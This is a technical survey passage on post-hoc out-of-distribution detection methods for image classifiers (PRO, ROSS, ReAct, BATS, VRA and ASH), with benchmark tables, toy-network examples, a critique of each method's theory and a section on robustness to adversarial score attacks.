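ODIN perturbs each image to raise its score and relies on ID scores rising more than OOD scores. *Leveraging Perturbation Robustness to Enhance Out-of-Distribution Detection*, by Chen, Yeh and colleagues (2025), presents PRO ("perturbation-rectified OOD detection"), which perturbs the image to lower its score instead. PRO assumes that a small change can reduce a network's confidence more for an OOD image than for an ID image. If so, the lowest score near an image should separate ID from OOD better than the image's own score.

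### How PRO finds a low score

PRO takes a base score *S*, a step size ε and a number of steps *K*, and scores an image $x_0$ as follows.

1. Compute the score of the current image and its gradient with respect to the pixels.
2. Move every pixel value by ε in the direction that lowers the score:

$$x_t = x_{t-1} - \varepsilon \, \text{sign}\big(\nabla_x S(x_{t-1})\big)$$

3. Repeat from the altered image until there have been *K* steps.
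4. Return the lowest score along the way, including that of the original image:

$$S_{\text{PRO}}(x_0) = \min\{S(x_0), S(x_1), \dots, S(x_K)\}$$

Taking the minimum guarantees that the final score is never above the original one. Moving down the gradient alone doesn't guarantee this, and Chen and colleagues found that a large step raised many OOD scores. In their tests on CIFAR-10, small steps worked best, and performance improved steadily as *K* increased. They stopped at seven steps to limit computation.

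They applied PRO to four base scores, all computed from the softmax probabilities: MSP, MSP at a higher temperature, negative entropy ($\sum_k P_k \log P_k$, which is highest when one class has all the probability), and GEN, a generalised entropy:

$$S_{\text{GEN}} = -\sum_{j=1}^{M} p_j^{\gamma} (1 - p_j)^{\gamma}$$

Here $p_1, \dots, p_M$ are the *M* largest probabilities. The exponent γ was 0.1 or 0.01, which makes the score sensitive to classes with very little probability.

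### Results on standard and robust networks

The next table gives AUROC in percent on the standard OpenOOD networks, for near-OOD data and then for far-OOD data.

| ID data | MSP | PRO on MSP | GEN | PRO on GEN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 88.0 / 90.7 | 89.1 / 90.5 | 88.2 / 91.4 | 90.7 / 92.3 |
| CIFAR-100 | 80.3 / 77.8 | 80.8 / 78.3 | 81.3 / 79.7 | 81.4 / 79.8 |
| ImageNet | 76.0 / 85.2 | 76.9 / 85.5 | 76.9 / 89.8 | 76.6 / 89.3 |

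PRO clearly helps on CIFAR-10, especially on near-OOD data, where ODIN did worse than plain MSP. The gain is larger when measured by false alarms. Adding PRO to GEN cut FPR95 from 41.0% to 29.6%, averaged over the six OOD sets. OpenOOD v1.5 treats OOD as the positive class, so FPR95 here is the share of in-distribution inputs wrongly flagged as OOD when 95% of OOD inputs are detected.

PRO barely changes the averages on CIFAR-100, partly because gains on some datasets offset losses on others. With GEN, it raised AUROC on house numbers from 81.4% to 85.5% but lowered it on handwritten digits from 78.3% to 75.8%. On ImageNet, it slightly improves MSP and slightly worsens GEN. Chen and colleagues note that the same perturbation shifts ID scores more when a network has more classes, which weakens the premise behind PRO. Their example settings for MSP with temperature on ImageNet use a single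 step of 0.00001, which leaves the image almost unchanged.

They also expected PRO to work better on adversarially trained networks, meaning networks trained on images altered to cause mistakes. They argue that if the average training loss on such images stays below a bound $\mathcal{E}$, then the lowest MSP near an ID image stays above $e^{-\mathcal{E}}$ on average, assuming that the top class is the true one. A bound of 0.1 would keep that average above 0.90. But this argument covers only ID scores, so it doesn't show that OOD scores fall.

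The experiments don't really test this argument either, because the main "adversarially trained" networks came from *A Winning Hand*. In that paper, Diffenderfer, Bartoldson and colleagues (2021) removed many of a network's weights and trained on randomly altered or noisy images. They wanted the network to stay accurate under ordinary corruptions such as blur and bad weather, rather than adversarial attacks, so "robust" is a fairer name. The table shows average AUROC over six OOD sets for the CIFAR-10 networks.

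| CIFAR-10 network | MSP | PRO on MSP | GEN | PRO on GEN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 89.83 | 90.06 | 90.30 | 91.79 |
| LRR (pruned) | 91.63 | 91.62 | 92.14 | 95.00 |
| LRR-CARD-Deck (ensemble of pruned networks) | 93.47 | 93.68 | 93.67 | 94.13 |
| Binary-CARD-Deck (ensemble with two-valued weights) | 92.23 | 91.77 | 92.60 | 92.68 |
| AugMix-ResNeXt (trained on mixed, altered images) | 92.26 | 92.25 | 93.22 | 93.36 |

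The paper's main result comes from the LRR network, where PRO on GEN gained almost three points. On the other three robust networks it gained less than half a point, a smaller gain than on the standard network. On four robust CIFAR-100 networks, the change ranged from −0.3 to +0.6 points. Robust training may help PRO, but the evidence is weak because only one of the eight robust networks gained more than 0.6 points, and that network also differs from the standard one in architecture.

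PRO also had mixed results on ImageNet networks trained with image augmentation. On a network trained with PixMix, which blends training images with other pictures, it raised MSP's far-OOD AUROC from 85.6% to 87.2% but slightly lowered GEN's.

### Can raising and lowering the score both work?

ODIN and PRO look contradictory. ODIN's small step raises an image's log softmax score by about ε times the L1 norm of the gradient, while one small step of PRO on MSP lowers it by that amount. A large gradient therefore counts as evidence that the image is ID under ODIN but OOD under PRO, so the two methods adjust the ranking in opposite directions when the network and temperature are the same.

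Temperature is part of the answer. In the gradient formula for ODIN, confidence shrinks the gradient at *T* = 1 but not at a high temperature. ID images usually get more confident predictions, so at *T* = 1 their gradients can be smaller on average even if their logits are more sensitive to the input.

Suppose there are two classes, and the gradient of the gap between their logits has an L1 norm of 1,000 for an ID image and 400 for an OOD image. With two classes, multiplying these norms by (1 − MSP)/*T* gives the norms of the log-score gradient:

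| Case | ID image | OOD image |
|---|---|---|
| *T* = 1, with MSPs of 0.99 (ID) and 0.70 (OOD) | 10 | 120 |
| *T* = 1, with an MSP of 0.90 for both | 100 | 40 |
| *T* = 1,000 | 0.5 | 0.2 |

The measurements by Liang and colleagues and by Chen and colleagues can both be right, because they correspond to different rows. Liang and colleagues compared all images only at *T* = 1,000 and otherwise compared images with equal scores, so the larger ID gradients they measured correspond to the last two rows. Chen and colleagues plotted how far the MSP shifted for all images, regardless of their starting scores, which corresponds to the first row.

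But this doesn't explain why PRO improves detection. If how far a score fell depended only on its starting value, PRO would stretch or squeeze the scale and normally leave the order of the images unchanged. To fix a misranked pair with nearly equal scores, PRO has to lower the OOD image's score more than the ID image's. Liang and colleagues' equal-score result at *T* = 1 predicts that the ID image's score will fall further.

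Chen and colleagues list *T* = 1,000 as PRO's setting for MSP with temperature on CIFAR-10, and at that temperature the shrinking effect is gone. PRO still reached an average AUROC of 91.48%, compared with 89.83% for plain MSP and 90.00% for energy. Their tables include no result for *T* = 1,000 without the perturbation, so it is unclear how much of this gain comes from the perturbation rather than the temperature.

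The remaining explanations are that the networks differ (a DenseNet and a ResNet-18), that the OOD sets differ, or that the gradient at the original image poorly predicts the lowest score several steps away. Measuring both quantities at equal starting scores on one network would help decide between them. The OpenOOD results favor lowering the score on CIFAR-10, but they don't show that lowering it is better in general.

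### Random noise instead of a gradient

A simpler way to test whether a score is fragile is to change the image at random. Kalita and Singh (2026), in *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?*, applied six mild changes, including a slight rotation, blur and noise, and measured how much the predicted label and the confidence moved. They mainly wanted to detect classification errors, and ran into the same problem of equal scores. Among images with a similar gap between the top two logits, the size of the logit changes predicted errors with an AUROC of only 51.5%, so stability added little to what confidence already showed.

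Their OOD results on 14 CIFAR-10 networks were a little more encouraging. The combined stability score was worse than MSP on both house numbers (84.1% against 89.0%) and CIFAR-100 (84.4% against 85.3%). A noise-only version beat MSP on house numbers, at 91.0%, but not on CIFAR-100, at 84.6%.

*A Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection Framework via Synergistic Smoothing* (Stoica, Hekal and Lomuscio, 2026) presents ROSS, which combines the score with its stability.

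1. Make 25 copies of the image and add independent Gaussian noise to each, with a standard deviation of 0.1.
2. Compute the base score of every copy.
3. Take the median of these scores, $S_{\text{med}}$.
4. Measure their spread by the median absolute deviation, $\sigma_{\text{med}}$, which is the median distance of the 25 scores from $S_{\text{med}}$.
5. Reward a small spread, but only if the median is above a cutoff *c*:

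$$S_{\text{ROSS}} = \min(c, S_{\text{med}}) + \max(0, S_{\text{med}} - c)\left(1 + \frac{\lambda}{\sigma_{\text{med}}}\right)$$

Here λ is the weight of the stability bonus, 0.05 by default, rather than a decision threshold. The cutoff *c* is the value that 95% of held-out ID images exceed. Suppose *c* is 0.5, an ID image has a median of 0.90 and a spread of 0.02, and an OOD image has a median of 0.92 and a spread of 0.10. The median alone wrongly ranks the OOD image higher. ROSS gives the ID image 0.5 + 0.40 × 3.5 = 1.90 and the OOD image 0.5 + 0.42 × 1.5 = 1.13. An image with a median of 0.3, below the cutoff, keeps 0.3 as its score however stable it is, because some far-OOD images have low, very steady scores.

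Under this formula, ROSS is above *c* exactly when the median is above *c*. At the usual threshold of *c*, set to accept 95% of ID images, ROSS therefore gives the same decisions as the median alone. The bonus only reorders images that this threshold already accepts, which can change AUROC, as well as FPR95 when OOD counts as the positive class.

### What the noise costs on ordinary images

The next table shows average AUROC without any attack. The first column comes from Chen and colleagues' tests on the standard OpenOOD networks, which Stoica and colleagues also used.

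| ID data | GEN, no noise | Median of GEN over noisy copies | ROSS on GEN |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 90.30 | 83.73 | 84.72 |
| CIFAR-100 | 80.23 | 69.85 | 69.83 |
| ImageNet | 84.60 | 84.18 | 84.21 |

Noise lowers performance by five to ten points on the CIFAR datasets and has almost no effect on ImageNet. The stability bonus adds one point on CIFAR-10 and makes practically no difference elsewhere. Even on CIFAR-10, the gain depends on the base score. With energy as the base score, the median alone reached 87.49% and ROSS reached 84.42%.

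The premise that OOD scores are less stable also fails on the larger tasks. Stoica and colleagues tested the spread on its own, taking a small spread to indicate an ID image. AUROC was 70.45% on CIFAR-10, 34.35% on CIFAR-100 and 38.44% on ImageNet. The last two are well below 50%, which means that the ID images usually had less stable scores than the OOD images.

### Attacks on the score

The main reason to accept these losses is to protect against deliberate manipulation. An attacker can also use the gradients that PRO and ODIN rely on. A change too small to notice can lower an ID image's score, causing a false alarm, or raise an OOD image's score so that the detector accepts it. Lorenz, Fernandez and colleagues (2024), in *Deciphering the Definition of Adversarial Robustness for post-hoc OOD Detectors*, examined 16 post-hoc detectors under attack and noted that most earlier studies had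 neglected the problem.

Stoica and colleagues attacked detectors by perturbing inputs to raise or lower their scores. The table gives average AUROC on CIFAR-10 when the attack can change each pixel value by at most 4/255 (four brightness levels). For the first three detectors, the figures without an attack are from Chen and colleagues.

| Detector | No attack | ID scores pushed down | OOD scores pushed up |
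|---|---|---|---|
| GEN | 90.30 | 52.36 | 24.07 |
| ODIN | 86.26 | 50.43 | 25.85 |
| PRO on GEN | 91.79 | 71.85 | 41.28 |
| ROSS on GEN | 84.72 | 71.95 | 71.62 |

An AUROC of 24% means that the attacked OOD images usually score higher than the ID images. PRO is robust to attacks that lower ID scores, probably because its own search also lowers the scores of the untouched OOD images. It is much less robust to attacks that raise OOD scores. On CIFAR-10, ODIN is about as vulnerable as GEN to both kinds of attack, although Stoica and colleagues expected it to have the opposite weakness to PRO. On CIFAR-100, PRO's advantage disappears (24.03% and 22.78%), while ROSS stays at around 57%.

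The protection comes mostly from the noise and the median. An attack adjusts many pixels together to exploit a particular weakness of the network, and random noise can disrupt that adjustment. To move the median, the attack has to shift the scores of about half the copies. More noise gives more protection up to a point, but the network also has more trouble recognising ordinary images. With ROSS on GEN and CIFAR-10, average AUROC was:

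| Noise level | No attack | OOD pushed up, 4/255 | OOD pushed up, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.025 | 91.15 | 55.65 | 18.94 |
| 0.05 | 89.55 | 66.65 | 43.85 |
| 0.1 | 84.72 | 71.62 | 54.32 |
| 0.25 | 58.84 | 57.21 | 50.46 |

Stoica and colleagues call the loss at a noise level of 0.1 minimal, but it is more than six points relative to the lightest noise. A level of 0.05 looks like a reasonable compromise if only weak attacks are likely. Against the stronger attack, even the best noise level performs barely above chance.

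A graphics card can process the 25 copies together, so the time per image on small CIFAR-10 images rose only from 9.6 to 11.43 milliseconds. A large network that already fills the card would probably slow down much more. Using five copies reduces the computation and gave AUROCs within one point of those for 25 under every attack tested.

These results come from particular attacks and carry no guarantee. The main tests targeted the base score rather than ROSS itself. Stoica and colleagues also tried an attack that accounted for the noise, using five noisy copies, and it was slightly weaker than the standard one. Kalita and Singh's results for their own stability score were less reassuring. The score separated clean from attacked images with an AUROC of 81%, but this fell to 9% when the attack also aimed to keep the prediction stable. Evading the detector made the attacks less effective, as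 only 6% of them still changed the predicted class. This may not matter to an attacker who only wants an OOD image accepted, since the predicted class doesn't need to change.

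## Clipping large activations: ReAct

ReAct, short for "rectified activations", puts an upper limit on the penultimate activations. Unlike ODIN, PRO and ROSS, it doesn't change the image and run it through the network again. Sun and colleagues proposed it after comparing how ID and OOD images activate a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. They averaged each penultimate unit's activation over many images. The averages were nearly the same for every unit on ID images but varied widely on OOD images, where a few units had very high averages. Limiting each unit's activation makes it harder for a few units to produce a large logit by themselves.

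### Setting and applying the limit

ReAct has one setting of its own, the percentile *p*. It works as follows.

1. Run a set of ID images through the network and collect their penultimate activations.
2. Set the limit *c* to the value that *p*% of these activations fall below.
3. For a new input, replace each activation $h_i$ by

$$\bar{h}_i = \min(h_i, c)$$

4. Recompute the logits from the clipped activations, using the original weights and biases.
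5. Compute a base score from the new logits, usually the energy score, and compare it with the threshold λ.

All units share the same *c*. On the ResNet-50, *p* = 90 gives *c* = 1.00. One in ten ID activations exceeds this limit, about 205 of the 2,048 units for an average ID image, so ReAct clips much more than rare outliers. Clipping can change the predicted class, but the system can take its prediction from the original activations, which leaves ID accuracy unchanged.

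On the toy network from the first section, a limit of *c* = 2 fixes the misranked pair. The ID activations (2.0, 1.6, 0.5, 0.3) do not exceed the limit, so the energy score stays at about 3.85. Clipping changes the OOD activations from (0.3, 0.2, 0.1, 3.8) to (0.3, 0.2, 0.1, 2.0), which lowers the logit for class B from 3.9 to 2.1 and the energy score from 3.96 to about 2.41. The other two base scores now also rank the pair correctly. The MSP is 0.78 for the ID input and 0.73 for the OOD input, and the maximum logits are 3.6 and 2.1.

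### Why clipping should reduce OOD activations more

Sun and colleagues explain the effect with a simple statistical model. They treat an ID activation as a draw from a Gaussian distribution with centre μ and standard deviation σ, with negative values set to zero as a ReLU does. For OOD activations they use a positively skewed distribution with the same centre but a larger σ.

Clipping removes whatever part of an activation lies above *c*. The average reduction therefore depends on how often activations exceed *c* and by how much. If the upper side of the distribution is longer by a factor *a*, and *c* is at least μ, the average reduction is

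$$R = a^2 \sigma \, \phi(d) - a(c-\mu)\big(1-\Phi(d)\big), \qquad d = \frac{c-\mu}{a\sigma}$$

Here φ is the standard normal density, and Φ(*d*) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below *d*. Setting *a* = 1 gives the ID case. The next table gives the formula's values for μ = 0.5 and *c* = 1, with illustrative values of σ and *a*.

| Activations | σ | *a* | Average reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
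| ID | 0.5 | 1 | 0.04 |
| OOD, more variable | 1 | 1 | 0.20 |
| OOD, more skewed | 0.5 | 1.4 | 0.14 |
| OOD, both | 1 | 1.4 | 0.48 |

Either property alone makes clipping remove more from the OOD activations, and together they have a much larger effect.

Some of these assumptions come from measurements. The skew appeared in the unit averages for all four ImageNet OOD sets, and OOD activations varied more from unit to unit than ID activations. Sun and colleagues treat the skew as an empirical fact without explaining it. They also base the Gaussian shape on activation statistics from ImageNet. The model uses the same centre μ for ID and OOD activations and the same distributions for all units, although the OOD averages differed widely between units.

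In *Scaling for Training Time and Post-hoc Out-of-distribution Detection Enhancement*, Xu, Chen and colleagues (2023) used a chi-square test to check the Gaussian assumption on ImageNet and five OOD sets. The average p-values ranged from 0.083 to 0.296, all above the usual 0.05 cutoff for rejecting the assumption. This is weak support, because a test can fail to reject the assumption when the distribution is only roughly Gaussian.

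The model may also not hold for other networks. If ID and OOD activations share a centre and the OOD ones vary more, the ratio μ/σ must be lower for OOD data. Xu and colleagues found a lower ratio on ImageNet, but *Ranked Activation Shift for Post-Hoc Out-of-Distribution Detection* reports a higher one in three of the four main OpenOOD setups.

### From activations to logits

A larger reduction in the activations does not automatically mean a larger reduction in the logits. Suppose clipping lowers every OOD activation by δ more, on average, than it lowers the corresponding ID activation. The extra drop in the logit of class *k* is then

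$$\delta \sum_{i=1}^{m} w_{k,i}$$

This is positive only if the weights of class *k* have a positive sum. In the toy network each row of weights sums to 2, so the condition holds. A trained network can have many negative weights, and clipping a unit with a negative weight raises the logit. For example, if the weight is −1, lowering the activation from 3.8 to 2.0 raises the logit by 1.8.

Sun and colleagues impose the condition "without loss of generality", since adding the same positive constant to every weight makes all the sums positive without changing any prediction. This also adds the constant times an input's total activation to each of its logits. MSP stays the same, but the energy score becomes a different score, because it now also increases with total activation. An argument that all OOD logits fall further is weak evidence about MSP, which depends only on the differences between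 logits.

The main experiments used the original weights and did not require the condition. Sun and colleagues report that adding the constant helped detection, which suggests the condition matters somewhat in practice.

Another gap in the calculation is that it treats the extra reduction as equal across units. In the measured activations, the excess is concentrated in particular units, so the effect on a logit depends on that class's weights for those units. Those weights can be negative even if the class's weights have a positive sum.

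A wider gap between average ID and OOD scores does not guarantee better detection. Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2024) point out in *Towards Optimal Feature-Shaping Methods for Out-of-Distribution Detection* that multiplying all activations by a large number widens the average gap without separating the two groups any better. The spread of the scores grows by the same factor. Detection depends on the gap relative to the spread, but the theory of Sun and colleagues covers only the gap.

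*Boosting Out-of-distribution Detection with Typical Features* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2022) argues that extreme activations are rare in training, so a classifier handles them poorly even when the image is ID. Clipping them makes the ID scores less variable, but a limit that is too low also changes ordinary activations and introduces a bias. The argument does not depend on OOD activations being larger than ID ones, so it may apply where the skewed model does not.

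### Batch normalisation and the oracle test

Sun and colleagues suggest that batch normalisation may cause the irregular activations, because it applies statistics stored from ID training data to OOD inputs. Suppose a channel has a stored mean of 1 and standard deviation of 0.5, but on some OOD dataset these are 3 and 2. A typical OOD value of 3 is then normalised to (3 − 1)/0.5 = 4, before the layer applies its learned scale and shift. With the OOD dataset's own statistics, it would be normalised to 0.

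They tested this by re-estimating the statistics on a batch of OOD images and using them to process the OOD data. The activations then had nearly the same mean and spread in every unit, much like those of ID images. They call this an oracle because a real detector does not know in advance which images are OOD. The table gives AUROC in percent for the energy score, with SUN and Places365 averaged.

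| OOD set | Energy | ReAct | Oracle |
|---|---|---|---|
| iNaturalist | 90.0 | 96.2 | 99.6 |
| SUN and Places365 | 84.4 | 92.9 | 98.7 |
| Textures | 86.0 | 89.8 | 91.4 |

Sun and colleagues treat the oracle as an upper bound and consider ReAct close to it. This is fair for Textures, but ReAct is still almost six points below the oracle on the scene datasets.

The oracle result is also hard to interpret as a measure of detection because the network processes ID and OOD images with different statistics, and part of the improvement could come from that difference in treatment. *DisCoPatch* (2025) has a related problem. Its model, which was built for OOD detection, normalises each test batch by its own statistics. Each batch contained only ID or only OOD images, so an image's score depended on the other images in its batch. Increasing the batch size from 32 to 64 images cut near-OOD FPR95 from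 28.6% to 2.2%. The oracle test is therefore good evidence that mismatched statistics contribute to the irregular activations, but weaker evidence of how much detection error they cause.

Other normalisation methods provide a useful check. Group normalisation computes its statistics from groups of channels within a single image, and weight normalisation rescales the weights instead of the activations. Neither uses a stored mean and variance of the activations, so the mismatch cannot occur. ReAct still helped networks trained with both methods on ImageNet:

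| Normalisation | FPR95, energy | FPR95, ReAct | AUROC, energy | AUROC, ReAct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Batch | 58.41 | 31.43 | 86.17 | 92.95 |
| Group | 66.28 | 51.58 | 85.38 | 87.48 |
| Weight | 50.34 | 26.80 | 87.62 | 93.76 |

With weight normalisation, ReAct removed 47% of the wrongly accepted OOD images, about the same share as with batch normalisation (46%). The weight-normalised network also showed irregular activations on OOD images, so stored statistics can't be the whole cause. Sun and colleagues suggest that any network adapts to its ID data during training and behaves irregularly on other data. This is plausible but too broad to predict which networks will benefit from ReAct. The smaller gain with group normalisation might mean that mismatched statistics add to the problem, but three networks are too few to tell.

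### Results on ImageNet and CIFAR

In the main ImageNet tests, Sun and colleagues used the energy score with *p* = 90, which they had chosen using noise images. The table shows FPR95 in percent before and after clipping.

| OOD set | ResNet-50 | MobileNet-v2 |
|---|---|---|
| iNaturalist | 55.72 → 20.38 | 59.50 → 42.40 |
| SUN | 59.26 → 24.20 | 62.65 → 47.69 |
| Places365 | 64.92 → 33.85 | 69.37 → 51.56 |
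| Textures | 53.72 → 47.30 | 58.05 → 38.42 |
| Average | 58.41 → 31.43 | 62.39 → 45.02 |

ReAct changes only one line of the computation, but its average improvements are large. On the ResNet-50, its average FPR95 is also 25 points lower than ODIN's. Zhu and colleagues re-ran ReAct on pretrained networks and got similar results. Average FPR95 fell from 58.16% to 32.22% on a ResNet-50, from 60.00% to 46.70% on a MobileNet-v2, and from 50.85% to 35.45% on a DenseNet-121, which Sun and colleagues had not tested.

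On the ResNet-50, ReAct helped least on Textures, where FPR95 fell by only 6.4 points in the original test and 4.8 in the re-run. On the MobileNet-v2, Textures improved the most of the four sets. FPR95 on Textures also fell from 55.42% to 36.58% on the DenseNet-121, and from 61.65% to 13.74% on the weight-normalised network. The small gain on the ResNet-50 therefore seems to come from how that network responds to textures, rather than from a general failure of texture images to cause unusually high activations. Results on one network are thus a poor guide to results on another.

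Sun and colleagues tested ReAct on CIFAR with a ResNet-18 and six OOD sets. Clipping lowered average FPR95 from 71.93% to 59.61% with CIFAR-100 as ID data, but only from 35.60% to 32.91% with CIFAR-10. It also made some sets harder to detect. On cropped LSUN, FPR95 rose from 10.19% to 16.99% with CIFAR-10 and from 34.78% to 39.99% with CIFAR-100. Without clipping, the energy score did better on this set than on any of the others. When the base score works well, clipping may have little error to remove and can still discard useful information from the ID images.

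### How much to clip

The best clipping limit is a compromise. Sun and colleagues varied *p* on the ImageNet ResNet-50 and got these results, in percent, averaged over the four OOD sets. ID accuracy is measured with the clipped activations.

| *p* | Limit *c* | FPR95 | AUROC | ID accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No clipping | none | 58.41 | 86.17 | 75.08 |
| 99 | 2.25 | 44.57 | 90.45 | 75.12 |
| 95 | 1.50 | 35.39 | 92.39 | 74.76 |
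| 90 | 1.00 | 31.43 | 92.95 | 73.75 |
| 85 | 0.84 | 34.08 | 92.05 | 72.91 |
| 80 | 0.72 | 41.51 | 89.54 | 71.93 |
| 65 | 0.50 | 74.62 | 74.14 | 67.14 |
| 10 | 0.06 | 74.70 | 57.55 | 1.22 |

Clipping the top 1% of activations gives about half of the possible gain and does not hurt accuracy. Any *p* from 85 to 95 keeps FPR95 within four points of the best value. Detection worsens quickly below 85. At *p* = 65, the detector accepts more OOD images than it would without clipping, although the network still classifies 67% of ID images correctly. Good classification accuracy therefore does not guarantee that the limit is high enough for detection.

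The toy network shows why the curve turns.

| Limit *c* | ID logits (A, B, C) | ID energy score | OOD energy score |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 3.6, 0.8, 2.1 | 3.85 | 3.96 |
| 3 | 3.6, 0.8, 2.1 | 3.85 | 3.23 |
| 2 | 3.6, 0.8, 2.1 | 3.85 | 2.41 |
| 1 | 2.0, 0.8, 1.5 | 2.65 | 1.79 |
| 0.5 | 1.0, 0.8, 1.0 | 2.04 | 1.57 |
| 0.1 | 0.2, 0.2, 0.2 | 1.30 | 1.30 |

Lowering the limit *c* to 2 reduces only the OOD input's activations, so the gap between the scores grows. Below 2, clipping also reduces the strong ID activations that support class A, so the ID score falls faster than the OOD score and the gap shrinks. At *c* = 0.5, classes A and C tie, which makes the prediction ambiguous too. At *c* = 0.1, every activation of both inputs equals the limit, so the two inputs can't be distinguished.

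The Gaussian model also predicts that the loss accelerates as the limit falls. An ID activation loses about 0.01σ on average when the limit is two standard deviations above the centre, 0.08σ when it is one standard deviation above, and 0.40σ when it is at the centre. OOD activations lose more at each limit if they are more variable and skewed, but they have less excess left to remove as the limit falls, so lowering it further mostly removes ordinary signal that both groups share.

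### Clipping earlier layers

Large activations can arise anywhere in the network, and clipping them earlier might work better. Sun and colleagues tested this by clipping the outputs of ResNet-50's four main blocks, one at a time. Clipping at the fourth block is the standard method, since that block's output leads directly to the penultimate activations.

Zhu and colleagues ran a similar test with their own variant, BATS. Before the ReLU, BATS clips each channel's values at both ends, a fixed number of standard deviations either side of the channel's training mean. It calculates this range from the parameters stored in each batch normalisation layer. The table gives average FPR95 on the four ImageNet OOD sets.

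| Where the clipping happens | ReAct | BATS |
|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 58.41 | 58.16 |
| Block 1 | 84.83 | 59.08 |
| Block 2 | 76.25 | 57.62 |
| Block 3 | 63.87 | 53.84 |
| Block 4 | 31.43 | 27.11 |
| All four blocks | not tested | 26.12 |

Early layers respond to edges, colors and other simple features that ID and OOD images share. Sun and colleagues found that the activation patterns of the two groups were much less distinct there, so clipping does little to separate them. Clipping early layers with ReAct substantially harms detection, probably because the later layers then receive inputs unlike those in training. BATS does almost no harm in the first two blocks and helps a little in the third, perhaps because it sets a separate range for each channel, which may preserve more of the ordinary signal than a single limit. Even so, clipping all four blocks with BATS improves on clipping the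 last block alone by only one point.

### Is a flat upper limit the best shape?

ReAct leaves every activation below *c* unchanged and treats everything above it alike. Xu, Lian and colleagues (2023), in *VRA*, asked which function *g* of a single activation *z* would widen the average gap between ID and OOD activations the most, with a penalty for changing ID activations. The answer has a simple form:

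$$g(z) - z = \lambda \, (1 - r(z))$$

Here *r*(*z*) is the density of OOD activations at *z* divided by the density of ID activations there, and λ, which is not the decision threshold, sets how strongly the function changes the values. The function lowers a value by λ if it is twice as common in OOD data as in ID data, and raises it by λ/2 if it is half as common.

On ImageNet, high activations were relatively more common in OOD data, which supports clipping them. Very low activations were also relatively more common, but ReAct does not change them. VRA therefore clips high activations and sets low ones to zero. On the ResNet-50, this cut average FPR95 from ReAct's 31.43% to 25.49%. Most of the improvement came from Textures, where FPR95 fell from 47.30% to 21.47%, while it rose slightly on SUN and Places365. On this network, low activations seem to carry much of the information about textures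 that ReAct does not use.

Zhao and colleagues obtained a function similar to ReAct's by fitting it to data. They divided the range of activations into 100 intervals and fitted a multiplier for each one to widen the gap in maximum logit between ImageNet and iNaturalist images. ReAct multiplies an activation *z* by 1 if it is at most *c*, and by *c*/*z* if it is larger. The fitted multipliers were close to ReAct's for high activations but negative for low ones, so low activations lowered the input's score. The fit used a single OOD set, and other data could favor a different shape.

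Mondal, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *An Information-Theoretic Framework for Feature Construction in Out-of-Distribution Detection*, studied how the best function to apply to activations depends on the OOD data. They looked for functions that separate the ID and OOD distributions, with a penalty for keeping information that does not help tell them apart. With a strong penalty, which they associate with noisier OOD data, the best function flattens out at high values, as ReAct does. With a weak penalty, it turns downward, giving the largest activations lower values than moderately large ones. Setting small activations to zero is best when the OOD distribution has heavier tails.

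## Pruning or rescaling activations: ASH and SCALE

ReAct lowers the largest activations and leaves the rest unchanged. ASH (activation shaping) instead sets most of an input's smaller activations to zero, then keeps or enlarges the largest ones. Djurisic, Bozanic and colleagues (2022) introduced ASH in *Extremely Simple Activation Shaping for Out-of-Distribution Detection* without a theory of why it works. They guessed that large networks compute more features than they need, and that removing the surplus cleans up the representation.

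Xu and colleagues later argued that enlarging the surviving activations produces the benefit and that pruning the others does harm. Their method, SCALE, therefore enlarges every activation and prunes none. Whether pruning hurts seems to depend on the network.

### The three forms of ASH

Each form of ASH first sets to zero every penultimate activation at or below the *p*-th percentile of the input's activations, $P_p(h)$. At *p* = 90 on a ResNet-50, about 205 of the 2,048 activations remain. Unlike ReAct, ASH computes a new threshold for each input and needs no ID data.

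Two sums and their ratio define the rest of the method:

$$Q = \sum_{i=1}^{m} h_i, \qquad Q_p = \sum_{i:\, h_i > P_p(h)} h_i, \qquad r = \frac{Q}{Q_p}$$

*Q* is the input's total activation and $Q_p$ is the part that survives pruning. If *n* activations survive, then:

- ASH-P (prune) leaves the survivors unchanged.
- ASH-B (binarise) sets every survivor to *Q*/*n*.
- ASH-S (scale) multiplies every survivor by $e^r$.

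The final layer then computes the logits as usual, and the energy score is the default base score.

Sources disagree about the constant in ASH-B. *Ranked Activation Shift for Post-Hoc Out-of-Distribution Detection* gives it as the mean of the survivors, $Q_p/n$. The original algorithm uses *Q*/*n*, where *Q* is the sum of the activations before pruning, and so does the open-source OOD detection library pytorch-ood (*Source code for pytorch_ood.detector.ash*). The original constant is *r* times the mean of the survivors, so ASH-B also includes a form of scaling.

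On the toy network, with *p* = 50 so that two of the four activations survive, the three forms give these results:

| Method | ID activations | OOD activations | ID energy score | OOD energy score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.0, 1.6, 0.5, 0.3 | 0.3, 0.2, 0.1, 3.8 | 3.85 | 3.96 |
| ASH-P | 2.0, 1.6, 0, 0 | 0.3, 0, 0, 3.8 | 3.75 | 3.85 |
| ASH-B | 2.2, 2.2, 0, 0 | 2.2, 0, 0, 2.2 | 4.52 | 2.95 |
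| ASH-S | 6.79, 5.43, 0, 0 | 0.88, 0, 0, 11.11 | 12.22 | 11.11 |

Pruning alone leaves the pair in the wrong order. ASH-B corrects the order by lowering the outsized activation from 3.8 to 2.2, much as clipping would. ASH-S raises that activation to 11.11 but still corrects the order, because it scales up the ID activations by a larger factor.

### Results and ablations for ASH

Djurisic and colleagues reused the ImageNet test from the ReAct paper. They also tested DenseNets trained on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 against six OOD datasets. The table gives average FPR95 in percent.

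| Method | ImageNet, ResNet-50 | ImageNet, MobileNet-v2 | CIFAR-10, DenseNet | CIFAR-100, DenseNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Energy | 58.41 | 62.39 | 26.55 | 68.45 |
| ReAct | 31.43 | 45.02 | 26.45 | 62.27 |
| ASH-P | 50.32 | 57.15 | 23.45 | 64.53 |
| ASH-B | 22.73 | 35.66 | 20.23 | 48.73 |
| ASH-S | 22.80 | 38.67 | 15.05 | 41.40 |

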